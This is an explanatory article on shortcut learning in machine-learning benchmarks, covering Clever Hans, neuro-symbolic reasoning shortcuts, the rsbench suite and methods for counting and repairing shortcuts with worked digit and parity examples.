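# Shortcut learning in benchmarks and how to build tests with controllable shortcuts

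## What a shortcut is and why a high score can hide it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to score machine-learning models. Shortcut learning happens when a model gets those answers right without using the ability the benchmark's designers meant to test. Psychologists met the same problem in animals. The best-known case is Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in Germany around 1904 who appeared to add, read, tell the time and recognise musical tones, answering by tapping a hoof. His owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, charged no admission, and a commission of thirteen people found no trick.

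In *Clever Hans* (English edition, 1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he then varied the conditions of the horse's performance. Hans gave 90 to 100% correct responses when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10% when the questioner did not, a rate Pfungst attributed to chance. Pfungst also fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner, but in only two of the 35 in which he could not. He was responding to the questioner's head movements. Questioners leaned slightly forward after posing a problem, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, they gave a tiny involuntary upward jerk of the head, and he stopped. Pfungst reports that a person who knew these signs could make Hans respond at will by giving them deliberately.

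An earlier round of tests with smaller blinders had nearly hidden Hans's reliance on seeing the questioner. In 39 of its 108 tests, nobody could be sure whether Hans had peered over the edge of the blinders, and he got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted these as tests without sight. Combined with the 25 tests in which Hans certainly could not see the questioner, they give a score a little above half, which would suggest that he could often answer correctly without seeing the questioner.

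Hans did tap the correct answers, but people wrongly inferred that he could do arithmetic. It is easy to make the same mistake with a benchmark score, because accuracy measures whether a model's answers are right without showing how the model reached them.

### Shortcuts that rely on a cue in the input

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real use. A decision rule is the function from input to answer that a trained network computes. In one of the paper's examples, most photographs of cows show grass, so a network can label nearly all of them correctly by detecting grass. Networks of the late 2010s did fail on cows photographed on a beach. The paper also discusses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. On a dataset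 that asks for the correct line of argument, BERT scored above chance by detecting the word "not", and its score fell to chance once researchers removed such superficial correlations from the data. Far stronger language models have since replaced BERT, so this example illustrates how a shortcut works but doesn't measure current systems.

Ordinary testing misses shortcuts because researchers usually shuffle the available data and split it at random into a training set and a test set, so any cue that goes with the answer in one set also goes with it in the other. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: judging by shape, counting white pixels (the moons are smaller),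 and going by position. All three pass a test drawn from the same distribution. When the researchers moved the objects to other positions, the network's performance dropped to random guessing, which showed that it had learned position.

A test that differs systematically from the training data is called out-of-distribution, and it is informative because the candidate rules give different answers there. Enlarging the dataset is a poor substitute. Geirhos and colleagues point out that very large datasets still contain plenty of shortcut opportunities, since many of them come from real regularities in the world, such as cows grazing on grass. In the star and moon pictures, shape is the proper rule only because the designers intended it to be, and a rule is a shortcut only relative to such an intention.

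The same paper acknowledges a limit to this argument. The presence of a shortcut does not prove that a model used it, and neural networks may well acquire the ability in question. But we cannot infer the ability from the dataset score until someone has ruled out the shortcut. The paper argues that a dataset is useful only as long as it remains a good proxy for the ability of interest.

### Shortcuts that rely on misidentified concepts

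Grass and the word "not" are input shortcuts, which are cues in the input that happen to go with the answer. A model can fail in a different way even when it responds to the right objects and obeys the right rules. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) analyse this failure, which they call a reasoning shortcut, in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* and illustrate it with a self-driving car.

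The car receives an image from its camera and must output a label, "stop" or "go", which is the final answer that training rewards. The label follows from concepts, which are meaningful properties of the scene. The two that matter here are whether there is a red light and whether there is a pedestrian. The knowledge, written K, is the stated rule that turns concepts into a label: stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, otherwise go. A neural network predicts the concepts from the image, and a reasoning component applies K to them. Researchers call this combination a neuro-symbolic model.

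Now suppose the network reports "red light" whenever the scene contains a red light or a pedestrian, and never reports a pedestrian. The table shows how this network behaves in each of the four possible scenes, first under the ordinary rule and then under a new rule for an ambulance on an emergency call. The new rule lets the ambulance pass red lights but still requires it to stop for pedestrians.

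| In the scene | Concepts the model reports | Ordinary rule: correct label / model's label | Ambulance rule: correct label / model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | go / go | go / go |
| Red light only | Red light | stop / stop | go / go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | stop / stop | stop / **go** |
| Both | Red light | stop / stop | stop / **go** |

The model makes no errors under the ordinary rule, but in the ambulance the same network drives at pedestrians. A network that reported pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians would also make no errors under the ordinary rule. In the ambulance, it would drive on when a pedestrian stood in the road and wait at red lights when the road was clear.

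Nothing in the training procedure discourages either confusion. Training adjusts the network to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the labels. Concepts affect the loss only through the label they produce, because annotating every image with its concepts is expensive and designers usually skip it. The network that confuses pedestrians with red lights therefore reaches the same loss as the one that recognises both, and training does not favour either. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the combination of knowledge that lets the right label follow from wrong concepts and a network flexible enough to learn those concepts. The 2023 analysis limits the term "reasoning shortcut" to wrong concepts that fit the training labels as well as possible, which excludes errors caused by training too briefly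 or on too few examples.

Adding enough photographs of cows on beaches to the training set would make grass a poor predictor of cows, but no additional street scene would help the car. The training support is the set of concept combinations that occur in the training data, and it is exhaustive if it contains every combination. The four rows of the table are already exhaustive, and the data contain no misleading correlation or mislabelled image, yet the confusion still causes no label errors. Gaps in the support make the problem worse, because each missing combination removes a case in which a wrong concept might have produced a wrong label.

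In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues accept that a car which always stops when it should is good enough if the application needs only correct and rule-abiding labels. Problems arise when somebody uses the network's concepts for anything else. The car's explanation for stopping in front of a pedestrian would cite a red light that is not there. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would apply to whatever the network labels as pedestrians. Further training can also spread the error, since a network that later learns stop signs may equate them with its already corrupted concept of red lights. Marconato and colleagues concede that it is hard to establish how often deployed systems have this problem, but they list many research benchmarks on which models trained in the standard way have taken reasoning shortcuts.

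The ambulance works as an out-of-distribution test because it changes the rule but keeps the concepts the same. A network that recognises red lights and pedestrians will give the correct labels without retraining once the designer replaces the old rule with the new one. Moving the stars and moons instead kept the rule fixed and changed the pictures. Both tests rely on the fact that the intended and unintended solutions agree wherever training could check them, so a test must include cases where they disagree. The confused network in the table, for example, would get full marks on an ambulance test made up only of red lights on empty roads.

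### The models under comparison

Researchers have run the same tests on several families of model, which differ mainly in how they get from concepts to label.

DeepProbLog is a programming language that joins neural networks to probabilistic logic. The network assigns a probability to each concept, and the reasoning layer computes the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of all concept combinations c that lead to it:

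p(label | image) = Σ<sub>c</sub> p(label | c; K) · p(c | image)

If the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. Swapping the two probabilities still gives 0.92, so a car that confuses pedestrians with red lights is just as likely to stop. DeepProbLog gives probability zero to any label that violates the rules.

Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and replace "and", "or" and "not" with operations on these numbers. Training increases the degree to which the whole rule is satisfied. To make a prediction, the model takes the most probable concepts and picks the label that, combined with them, best satisfies the rule.

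The Semantic Loss uses the knowledge as a penalty during training. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to concept combinations consistent with the correct label, about 0.08 in the example above. After training, a neural layer predicts the label directly without using the rules, so its output can break them.

Concept bottleneck models also predict named concepts first, but they compute the label from those concepts with a learned linear layer instead of stated rules. They need annotations for at least some of the concepts, because without them nothing ties a unit in the middle of the network to the name "pedestrian", and the model amounts to a plain neural network.

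Plain neural networks go straight from image to label. Researchers use a technique called TCAV to search a trained network's internal activity for traces of concepts it may have formed, though the extraction can add noise. Because a plain network contains no explicit knowledge, the term "reasoning shortcut" does not strictly apply to it, but researchers can still measure how well the extracted concepts match the true ones.

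Networks using CLIP features are plain networks that take CLIP's representation of an image as input instead of the raw pixels. CLIP was trained beforehand on a large collection of captioned images, so these networks start with features it has already learned. Researchers also use TCAV to read out these networks' concepts.

DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and the Semantic Loss handle uncertainty in different ways, but Marconato and colleagues argued in 2023 that none of them avoids reasoning shortcuts by design, because the shortcuts are mainly a property of the knowledge and all three train against the same knowledge. The 2026 overview also argues that changing the architecture is not enough to avoid these shortcuts.

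### rsbench

Until 2024, the datasets for studying reasoning shortcuts were scattered. Existing suites for learning and reasoning ignored these shortcuts, and many datasets with annotated concepts required no reasoning. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) gathered old and new tasks into a suite called rsbench. It has arithmetic tasks on images of handwritten digits, logical tasks on digits and geometric shapes, and driving tasks on street scenes, including a version of the ambulance test. The suite also includes measures of how well a trained model's concepts match the true ones, and a program that counts a task's reasoning shortcuts before any model is trained on it. Most of the tasks have a data generator that produces test items from settings in a configuration file, so a designer can choose which concept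 combinations appear in training and which appear only in the test.

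## Choosing the rules and training examples that create a shortcut

To build a test with a known reasoning shortcut, a designer has to work out before training which wrong concepts would still produce the right labels. In 2023 Marconato and colleagues reduced this to an equation. Let g stand for the true concepts in an image, and let β stand for the rules, treated as a function from concepts to a label. A concept map α takes the true concepts to the ones the model reports, so the model's label is β(α(g)). The intended map changes nothing. Any other map is a shortcut if

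β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training support.

The self-driving car that reports pedestrians as red lights satisfies the equation because its labels are right in all four scenes. The equation does not include pixels or network weights, so a designer can solve small cases on paper.

Papers differ in whether they count the intended map among the solutions. The 2023 formula includes it, so a result of one means the task has no shortcut. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) subtracts it and calls a task shortcut-free when the result is zero.

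### What the equation assumes

The equation requires each image to come from only one combination of concepts, which fails if a van hides the pedestrian or a scrawled digit could be a 1 or a 7. It also requires the concepts to determine the label. Two digits have only one sum, but a traffic rule that permits either "go" or "turn left" on a clear road allows two labels for the same concepts. Marconato and colleagues show that a model can then fit the labels by mixing several concept maps, none of which would fit on its own. The equation does not cover such mixtures.

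Even when both assumptions hold, a network can split its probability between concepts, for example between a red light and a pedestrian. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues reports a theorem that lets designers ignore such splitting if the intended map is the equation's only solution. The theorem requires that splitting probability between concept combinations with different labels always makes the model less certain of its label. DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss meet this requirement.

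### Four things a designer can vary

The 2023 analysis traces the number of shortcuts to the knowledge, the training support, the training objective and the network's architecture.

A rule creates shortcuts by giving several concept combinations the same label, so coarser labels create more shortcuts. The 2026 overview compares two rules for a pair of concepts that each take the value 0 or 1. The rule Y = 2C₁ + C₂ gives each of the four combinations a different label, so a model that predicts every label correctly must also predict every concept correctly. The rule "C₁ or C₂" gives three of the four combinations the same label, so a model can confuse those three and still predict every label correctly.

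A designer can also remove shortcuts by requiring the network to predict a second label computed from the same concepts. Marconato and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to joining the two rules with "and", so it never adds a shortcut, but some may remain. For example, suppose the training examples are 4+5=9 and 3+2=5, and the second label records whether the first digit is larger than the second. A network that reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6 still gets both sums and both comparisons right.

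Widening the training support never increases the number of shortcuts, and a few well-chosen examples can remove them all. In the overview's example, the designer adds 5+5=10 and 5+3=8 to the same two pairs, 4+5=9 and 3+2=5. If one network reads each digit separately, it must read 5 correctly to get 5+5=10. Then 4+5=9 determines how it reads 4, 5+3=8 determines 3, and 3+2=5 determines 2.

A designer who wants a shortcut leaves such examples out. However, the overview's definition also covers maps that are correct on every training combination and wrong only on a combination that training omitted. A poor score on held-out combinations can therefore mean that the model learned the wrong concepts, or that it learned the right ones and failed to generalise. Checking its concepts on the training combinations shows which explanation is correct.

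The training objective can include more than label accuracy. Concept annotations exclude every map that disagrees with them, and if they cover every concept in every possible combination, only the intended map remains. A reconstruction term makes the network rebuild the image from its concepts, which excludes maps that merge different combinations. It would penalise a car that reports "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians, but not one that consistently swaps the two, because the swap loses no information. The objective can also reward a model for spreading its predictions over all concepts, but according to the overview, no known formal result shows that this reduces the number of shortcuts.

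Architecture limits which maps the network can represent. For two concepts with values 0 and 1, there are 4⁴ = 256 maps from the four true combinations to the four reported ones. Only 16 remain if each reported concept can depend only on its own true concept. This restriction, called disentanglement, would remove every shortcut from the car's rule. The "go" label on an empty road would force both reports to be negative when nothing is there, and each "stop" label for a single hazard would force the matching report to be positive. Digits printed side by side are easy to cut apart to impose this restriction, but nobody can cut a road picture into a red-light part and a pedestrian part in advance.

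### A worked example with four digits

Suppose the training pairs are 0+1=1, 0+2=2 and 1+3=4, and the same network reads every digit separately. Let a, b, c and d be its readings of the images of 0, 1, 2 and 3, each a whole number from 0 to 9. The labels require

a + b = 1, a + c = 2, b + d = 4.

The first equation allows a = 0 with b = 1, or a = 1 with b = 0. If a is 0, then c is 2 and d is 3, which is the intended reading. If a is 1, then c is 1 and d is 4. So the network can read 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4 and still get every training sum right.

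Labeling the same pairs with their products instead gives ab = 0, ac = 0 and bd = 3. The last equation means that b and d are 1 and 3, in either order. Since b is not zero, a must be 0, but c, which should be 2, can be any digit.

| Reading of 0, 1, 2, 3 | Sums (correct: 1, 2, 4) | Products (correct: 0, 0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 0, 0, 3 |
| 1, 0, 1, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 0, **1**, **0** |
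| 0, 1, 7, 3 | 1, **7**, 4 | 0, 0, 3 |
| 0, 3, 2, 1 | **3**, 2, 4 | 0, 0, 3 |

Only the intended reading satisfies both sets of labels. When Marconato and colleagues trained models in 2023 to predict both the sum and the product on a task of this kind, the models also learned nearly perfect concepts.

This works because the pairs overlap. A sum and a product together determine two numbers but not their order. If two digits add up to 1 and multiply to 0, the network can infer that they are 0 and 1, but not which image is which. One of these images also appears in the second pair, whose digits must be 0 and 2, so that image must be the 0. This identifies the 1 and the 2, and then the 3.

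When the training pairs share no digits, their sums and products don't determine the order of the digits within each pair. With the pairs 4+5 and 3+2, a network that reads every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20. The 2026 overview is therefore mistaken in claiming that adding products to these pairs leaves only the intended reading. Adding the comparison label from earlier as a third label would determine the order and remove the remaining shortcuts.

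The result also depends on using one network for both positions. If different networks read the left and right digits, the three sums allow ten readings instead of two. Including the products as well still leaves one shortcut, in which the left network reads 1 as 3 and the right network reads 3 as 1. A network that takes the whole image as input can output any two digits with the right sum, which gives 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 possibilities for the three sums alone.

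Takemura, Inoue and Nishino prove in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) that a shortcut-free task must rule out every swap of two concept values, but that ruling out these swaps is not enough. In the three-sum example, swapping any two of the four digits makes at least one sum wrong, yet the reading 1, 0, 1, 4 gets all three right. Checking swaps misses this shortcut because it changes all four digits and gives two of them the same value.

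### Why parity stays ambiguous

More pairs would have removed the shortcut from the addition task, but adding examples doesn't always work. Parity, also called XOR, is a counterexample. A string of bits, each 0 or 1, is labeled "odd" if it contains an odd number of ones and "even" otherwise. With two bits, 00 and 11 are labeled "even", while 01 and 10 are labeled "odd".

Even when the training set contains all four two-bit strings, each label only narrows the string down to a group of two. The network can report 01 for both odd strings, or flip every bit, and all its labels will still be correct. Any map that keeps each string within its group works, which makes 16 maps including the intended one. The designer can't rule out the other 15 by adding strings, because the training set already has them all. With three bits, each label covers four strings, and Marconato and colleagues found in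 2023 that every near-optimal model they trained on all eight strings had learned a shortcut unless they restricted its architecture. The ambiguity comes from the labels, so it applies equally to newer networks.

If one network reads each bit separately, the number of bits determines whether swapping 0 and 1 works as a shortcut. Flipping both bits of a two-bit string leaves its parity unchanged, so the network still predicts the correct label. With three bits, flipping them all changes the parity, so the prediction no longer matches the label.

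The overview credits Wang and colleagues (2023) with a quick check for tasks with such a shared network. A task passes if putting the same value in every position gives a different label for each value. Addition passes because sums such as 0+0 and 1+1 differ, but two-bit parity fails because 00 and 11 are both even. The training data must also include these repeated-value examples. A network trained only on 4+5 and 3+2 has many shortcuts, even though addition passes the check.

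### Perception, reasoning and ambiguity

We can't tell whether a test has a shortcut from how hard its concepts are to see or its rules are to apply, so Bortolotti and colleagues list three separate properties for the tasks in rsbench. Inputs are complex if the model must extract concepts from semi-realistic scenes with several objects. Knowledge is complex if the model must handle interrelated concepts or reason in several steps. Knowledge is ambiguous if it permits shortcuts even when the training data contain every combination of concepts and labels. The table classifies some of the suite's tasks by these properties, along with the plain digit addition on which its arithmetic tasks build.

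| Task | Perception | Reasoning | Shortcuts with exhaustive data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two digits | Easy: digits side by side | Easy: one sum | Not if the network reads each digit separately |
| CLE4EVR | Hard: rendered scenes with a varying number of objects | Easy: do two objects share both colour and shape? | Yes: consistently renaming the colours changes no label |
| Kand-Logic | Moderate: drawn shapes | Hard: do the images share a pattern of colours or shapes? | Yes: shape and colour can trade places |
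| BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA | Hard: street scenes | Hard: four actions from 20 interrelated concepts | Yes: red lights and pedestrians both mean "stop" |

Two-bit parity is ambiguous even though it would be easy on both counts. The rule Y = 2C₁ + C₂ is unambiguous no matter how cluttered the pictures are, as long as the concepts remain recognisable.

Changing a task's difficulty often changes its shortcuts too. MNMath, one of the arithmetic tasks in rsbench, lets the designer add equations. If the only training example is 3+4=7, the network can assign the two digits any pair of values that adds up to 7. Adding the equation 2×3+4=10 for the same images makes the reasoning harder and leaves only the intended values. In MNLogic, where the label is the truth value of a logical formula, a longer formula can instead add shortcuts. Bortolotti and colleagues give the example "(c₁ or c₂) and (c₁ or not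 c₂)", which looks harder than a formula with one clause but is true exactly when c₁ is true. The label carries no information about c₂, so a separate network for the second bit could output anything.

Making a task harder to perceive can also change the equation's solutions. Messier digits leave the equation unchanged until some become unreadable and the first assumption fails. But if concepts move from separate images into one scene, the model can no longer read them separately, and maps that the architecture had excluded become possible again. Kand-Logic has this problem even with simple drawings, because every object has both a shape and a colour. If a model's concepts are worse on the harder version of a task, the designer therefore has to check whether the equation still has the same solutions before attributing the difference to perception.

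### The order of the choices

A designer can sensibly start by choosing the concepts and the values that the model may output for them. In the worked example, a designer might limit the network to the digits 0 to 3 because no others occur in training. That would accidentally remove the only shortcut, which requires the network to classify the 3 as a 4.

Next, the designer should choose the rules and list which concept combinations share a label. If none do, no choice of training data can create a shortcut that fits every training label with wrong concepts. The designer then has to decide how the models will process the input. The arithmetic tasks in rsbench join their digits into a single image, so the designer has to specify in the test's description whether a model splits that image. If someone derives the two readings of the three sums but then trains a network on whole images, 28 further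 possibilities remain unexamined.

The designer can choose the training support only after fixing the rule and architecture, because the same examples leave different shortcuts under different rules and architectures. It is safest to list the permitted combinations explicitly. Sampling pairs at random and splitting them afterwards may include 0+0=0, which forces the network to recognize 0 correctly and removes the shortcut. Concept annotations or additional loss terms come next, and they can also remove the shortcut if the designer adds them without solving the equation again.

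Once these choices are fixed, the designer finds all the remaining maps, by hand for a few digits and with a counting program for anything larger, and picks test items on which their answers differ from the intended map's. Leaving a pair out of training does not guarantee that the answers will differ on it. In the worked example, 2+3 never occurs in training, but the shortcut maps it to 1+4, which still gives the correct answer, 5. The shortcut also maps 0+3 to 1+4, which gives 5 instead of 3.

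## Counting a task's shortcuts before any model is trained

To count a task's shortcuts, a designer tests every concept map α the network could learn against the equation β(α(g)) = β(g) and counts the maps that pass. In 2023 Marconato and colleagues proved that this total equals the number of ways to fit the training labels perfectly while always giving the same reading to the same true concepts. The proof assumes, as in the previous section, that each image comes from only one combination of concepts and that the concepts determine the label. The intended map always passes, so the total is at least one, and every other map that passes is a shortcut.

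### When the network can learn any map

A network that takes in a whole image can read each combination of concepts without regard to how it reads the others. If a combination occurs in training, the network can report any combination that has the same label. If training leaves it out, the network can report anything. These choices are independent, so we multiply them. Write n(g) for the number of combinations that share g's label, N for the number of all combinations and u for the number that training leaves out:

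number of maps = N<sup>u</sup> × ∏<sub>g in training</sub> n(g)

The self-driving car has four possible scenes, of which one means "go" and three mean "stop". If all four occur in training, the network can map each scene to any scene with the same label, which gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps. One of these is correct, and the other 26 are shortcuts. Three-bit parity (XOR) has eight strings, four odd and four even. The network can map each string to any of the four with the same label, which gives 4⁸ = 65,536 maps. In three-bit AND, only 111 has the label "true", so the network must read 111 correctly but can map each of the other seven strings to any of those seven, which gives 7⁷ = 823,543 maps.

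The total grows very quickly when training leaves combinations out. In the earlier task with the sums 0+1=1, 0+2=2 and 1+3=4, a network that takes in the whole image can read the three training pairs in 30 ways. It can read each of the other 97 pairs of digits in 100 ways, so the full count is 30 × 100⁹⁷, or 3 × 10¹⁹⁵. Almost all of that count comes from pairs left out of training, so a designer who wants to know whether the network could misread its training digits should report the 30 separately.

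The formula for the exhaustive case in the rsbench appendix overcounts. For each combination, Bortolotti and colleagues take the set of combinations that share its label and raise the set's size to the power of itself, then multiply the results together. That power already covers every member of the set, so the formula includes the same factor once per member. For three-bit parity it gives 4³², about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, although only 8⁸ = 16,777,216 maps exist. The correct formula, used in the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues, includes the factor once per label and gives 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536. The appendix repeats the mistake in its formula for incomplete training data. The counts that rsbench reports for AND and XOR come from a program that uses neither formula, and they match hand calculations.

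### When each reported bit depends on one true bit

Those counts assume a more limited network, in which each reported bit depends on exactly one true bit and no two share the same one. There are 3! = 6 ways to pair the reported bits with the true ones. Each reported bit can then copy its true bit, flip it, always be 0 or always be 1. That makes 6 × 4³ = 384 possible maps before we look at any labels.

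Suppose training contains all eight strings. For AND, the string 111 requires every reported bit to be 1 when its true bit is 1. The strings with a single 0 require the matching reported bit to be 0. Every reported bit must therefore copy its true bit, and only the six orderings remain. For XOR, a bit that stayed constant would make some labels wrong, so each reported bit either copies or flips its true bit. The number of flips must be even to leave the parity unchanged. We can flip no bits in one way and two bits in three ways, so the six orderings give 6 × 4 = 24 maps.

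Now suppose training contains only one string. For any true bit, two of the four functions output 0 and two output 1, so the network can produce each of the eight reports in 2³ = 8 ways per ordering. Four of the eight reports have the right parity, so 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 maps fit XOR. For AND, if the training string is 111, only the report 111 is acceptable, which leaves 6 × 8 = 48 maps. If it is any other string, the other seven reports are acceptable, which leaves 6 × 7 × 8 = 336.

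Bortolotti and colleagues publish the same five figures as numbers of reasoning shortcuts, but each total includes the intended map. Excluding it leaves 5, 23, 191, 47 and 335 shortcuts. The one-string totals also count some maps more than once. For example, a network that always outputs 111 behaves identically under all six orderings but adds six to the total. Counting each distinct behaviour once reduces 192 to 136, 48 to 34 and 336 to 238.

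The table compares these totals with those for other architectures. In the third column, the network is also given which true bit belongs in which position, and in the fourth, a single network takes all three bits as input. Every entry includes the intended map.

| Rule and training data | Any map | One true bit per reported bit, any order | Order known | One network for all bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
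| No labels | 16,777,216 | 384 | 64 | 4 |
| AND, all eight strings | 823,543 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR, all eight strings | 65,536 | 24 | 4 | 1 |
| AND, only 111 | 2,097,152 | 48 | 8 | 2 |
| AND, one other string | 14,680,064 | 336 | 56 | 2 or 3 |
| XOR, one string | 8,388,608 | 192 | 32 | 2 |

Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that XOR is more ambiguous than AND, based on counts of 24 for XOR and 6 for AND. This holds for the limited network, but a network that can learn any map has over twelve times as many options for AND as for XOR. We can't rank two rules by ambiguity without specifying the network that will read the input.

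A restriction that doesn't match the real network can also exclude the shortcut that matters from the count. For the car's rule, pairing each reported concept with one true concept leaves two maps, the intended one and the one that swaps red lights and pedestrians. The 27 unrestricted maps include the network that reports a red light for either hazard, but the pairing excludes it because its "red light" depends on two true concepts. Designers can't enforce the pairing on road pictures, so 27 is the safer count for the car.

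### How countrss works

Counting shortcuts by hand becomes impractical once a task has more than a few concepts. The counting program in rsbench, countrss, turns the problem into a logical formula whose solutions are the maps that fit the training labels.

1. A square matrix, O, has one yes/no entry for each pair of a true concept and a reported concept. "Yes" means that the reported concept depends on the true one.
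2. A larger matrix, A, does the same for the values of the concepts. One of its entries might mean "if the first true bit is 1, the second reported bit is 0". A constraint keeps the two matrices consistent: the block of A that links two concepts contains a "yes" exactly when O has a "yes" for them.
3. Each true value must lead to exactly one reported value. Two true values may lead to the same reported value, so a map can merge them.
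4. For every concept combination in the training support, the formula works out what A would report and requires the rules to give the correct label for that report.
5. The designer adds constraints that describe the architecture. One says that each true concept feeds a single reported concept. Another says that each reported concept draws on a single true concept, and together they give the pairing in the worked example. Concept annotations can go in as further constraints.

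The program then passes the formula to a model counter, which computes how many assignments of true and false satisfy it. Each satisfying assignment is one map. For three bits, O has 9 entries and A has 36, so there are 2⁴⁵ possible settings, about 35 trillion. The constraints on the map's form leave 384 of them, and the labels for XOR reduce that to 24.

An exact counter finds the true number of solutions but can run out of time or memory on a large formula. For more complex tasks, countrss can use an approximate counter instead. It adds random constraints that divide the solutions into groups of roughly equal size, counts the solutions in one group and multiplies by the number of groups.

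countrss works only on tasks that satisfy the two assumptions of the counting theorem. Bortolotti and colleagues say that every rsbench task qualifies except BDD-OIA, the set of real dashcam images. The 2026 overview, which shares several authors with rsbench, says that BDD-OIA does satisfy the assumptions. I would side with Bortolotti and colleagues and exclude any set of real photographs, because one vehicle can hide another or a distant traffic light can be unreadable.

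Task size also limits this method, because the program needs a constraint for each concept combination in the training support. In its standard form, Kand-Logic, the rsbench task with drawn shapes, has 18 concepts with three possible values each. If training is exhaustive, there are 3¹⁸ combinations, or about 387 million. Bortolotti and colleagues plan to improve scaling.

### Searching for a single alternative

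A designer who only wants to know whether a task has a shortcut doesn't need to count them all, because one alternative map is enough to prove it. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino write the rules and training examples as constraints on how the network reads each concept. They give these constraints to clingo, a solver for answer set programming. In this language, the user states what a solution must satisfy, and the solver searches for one.

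The procedure first checks that the intended map satisfies every constraint, which catches mistakes in the encoding. It then excludes the intended map and searches for another that fits. If there is none, the task has no shortcut among the maps under consideration. Otherwise, the designer gets a shortcut to inspect, which is more useful than a count when choosing test items. The solver can also continue until it has listed every alternative. Unlike countrss, this method leaves the intended map out of its totals.

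The paper's main example has four digits, 0 to 3, and two training sums, 0+3=3 and 1+2=3. One network reads all the digits, and each reading must be different, so the map is one-to-one. The readings of 0 and 3 must add up to 3, which leaves the value pairs {0, 3} and {1, 2}, each in either order. The digits 1 and 2 then take the remaining pair, again in either order. This gives 4 × 2 = 8 maps, which read the digits 0, 1, 2, 3 as

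0123, 0213, 1032, 1302, 2031, 2301, 3120 or 3210.

Seven of these are shortcuts. If the designer requires the network to read 1 correctly, it must also read 2 correctly, because the two readings must add up to 3. The digits 0 and 3 can still be swapped, so two maps remain, 0123 and 3120. The paper's introduction gives the number remaining as four, but the derivation in its appendix gives two.

The introduction most likely uses a different set of maps, in which different digits may share a reading. The network could then read 0 and 3 as 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 3 and 0, even after it has read 1 and 2 correctly. That leaves four maps, but the task would then start with 16 instead of eight.

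### Repairing a task

Takemura and colleagues use a greedy procedure to remove shortcuts that the search finds. The procedure picks a concept that the shortcut gives the wrong value, adds a constraint that fixes the concept to its intended value, and searches again. In training, such a constraint would amount to annotating that concept. Each round removes at least the shortcut that prompted it, so there can't be more rounds than shortcuts. In the four-digit example, fixing the digit 1 leaves one shortcut, and fixing 0 then removes it.

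A task with fewer shortcuts doesn't always need fewer annotations to repair, because a single annotation can settle several concepts at once. The paper includes a task with three symbols, 0, 1 and 2, in which each reading must be one higher than the last and 2 wraps around to 0. The maps that fit are 012, 120 and 201, and fixing the reading of any one symbol determines the other two. In the four-digit task, the two sums share no digits, so information about one pair doesn't always settle the order of the other.

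The paper also gives limits on how many concept labels a learner needs to single out the intended map. In the four-digit task, one label has four possible values and can't always separate eight maps, so the learner needs two in the worst case. Two are also enough, because once the learner finds out how to read 0 and then how to read 1, only the intended map is left.

Extra training sums can do the same job without any annotations. Call the readings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 a, b, c and d. Adding 0+1=1 and 0+2=2 to the original sums gives

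a + d = 3, b + c = 3, a + b = 1, a + c = 2.

Adding the last two equations gives 2a + b + c = 3. Since b + c = 3, a must be 0, and the other readings follow. This holds even if the network can read different digits as the same value. With only one of the two extra sums, a shortcut would remain.

### How hard these problems are in general

Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed alternative map is a shortcut, but confirming that a task has none means ruling out every alternative, and no known method does this quickly for all tasks. The proof turns an arbitrary logical formula into a task whose shortcuts correspond one for one to the formula's solutions. A fast way to confirm that tasks are free of shortcuts would therefore also give a fast way to confirm that formulas have no solution, which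 is a famously hard problem.

The same construction shows that counting shortcuts is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of a formula. Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard when the designer must choose from a list of constraints that can each fix several concepts. The problem resembles buying the fewest bundles that together contain everything on a shopping list.

These results describe the worst case. The solver took 0.29 to 0.53 seconds per task on the paper's eight rsbench tasks. It stopped at 10,000 maps, so "10,000 or more" in the table means that it reached this cap. The counts exclude the intended map, and the repair column covers maps that may treat different concepts as the same.

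| Task | Concepts to read | Shortcuts, readings may repeat | Shortcuts, one-to-one only | Concepts fixed by greedy repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | Failed |
| Kandinsky (reduced) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
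| SDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | Failed |

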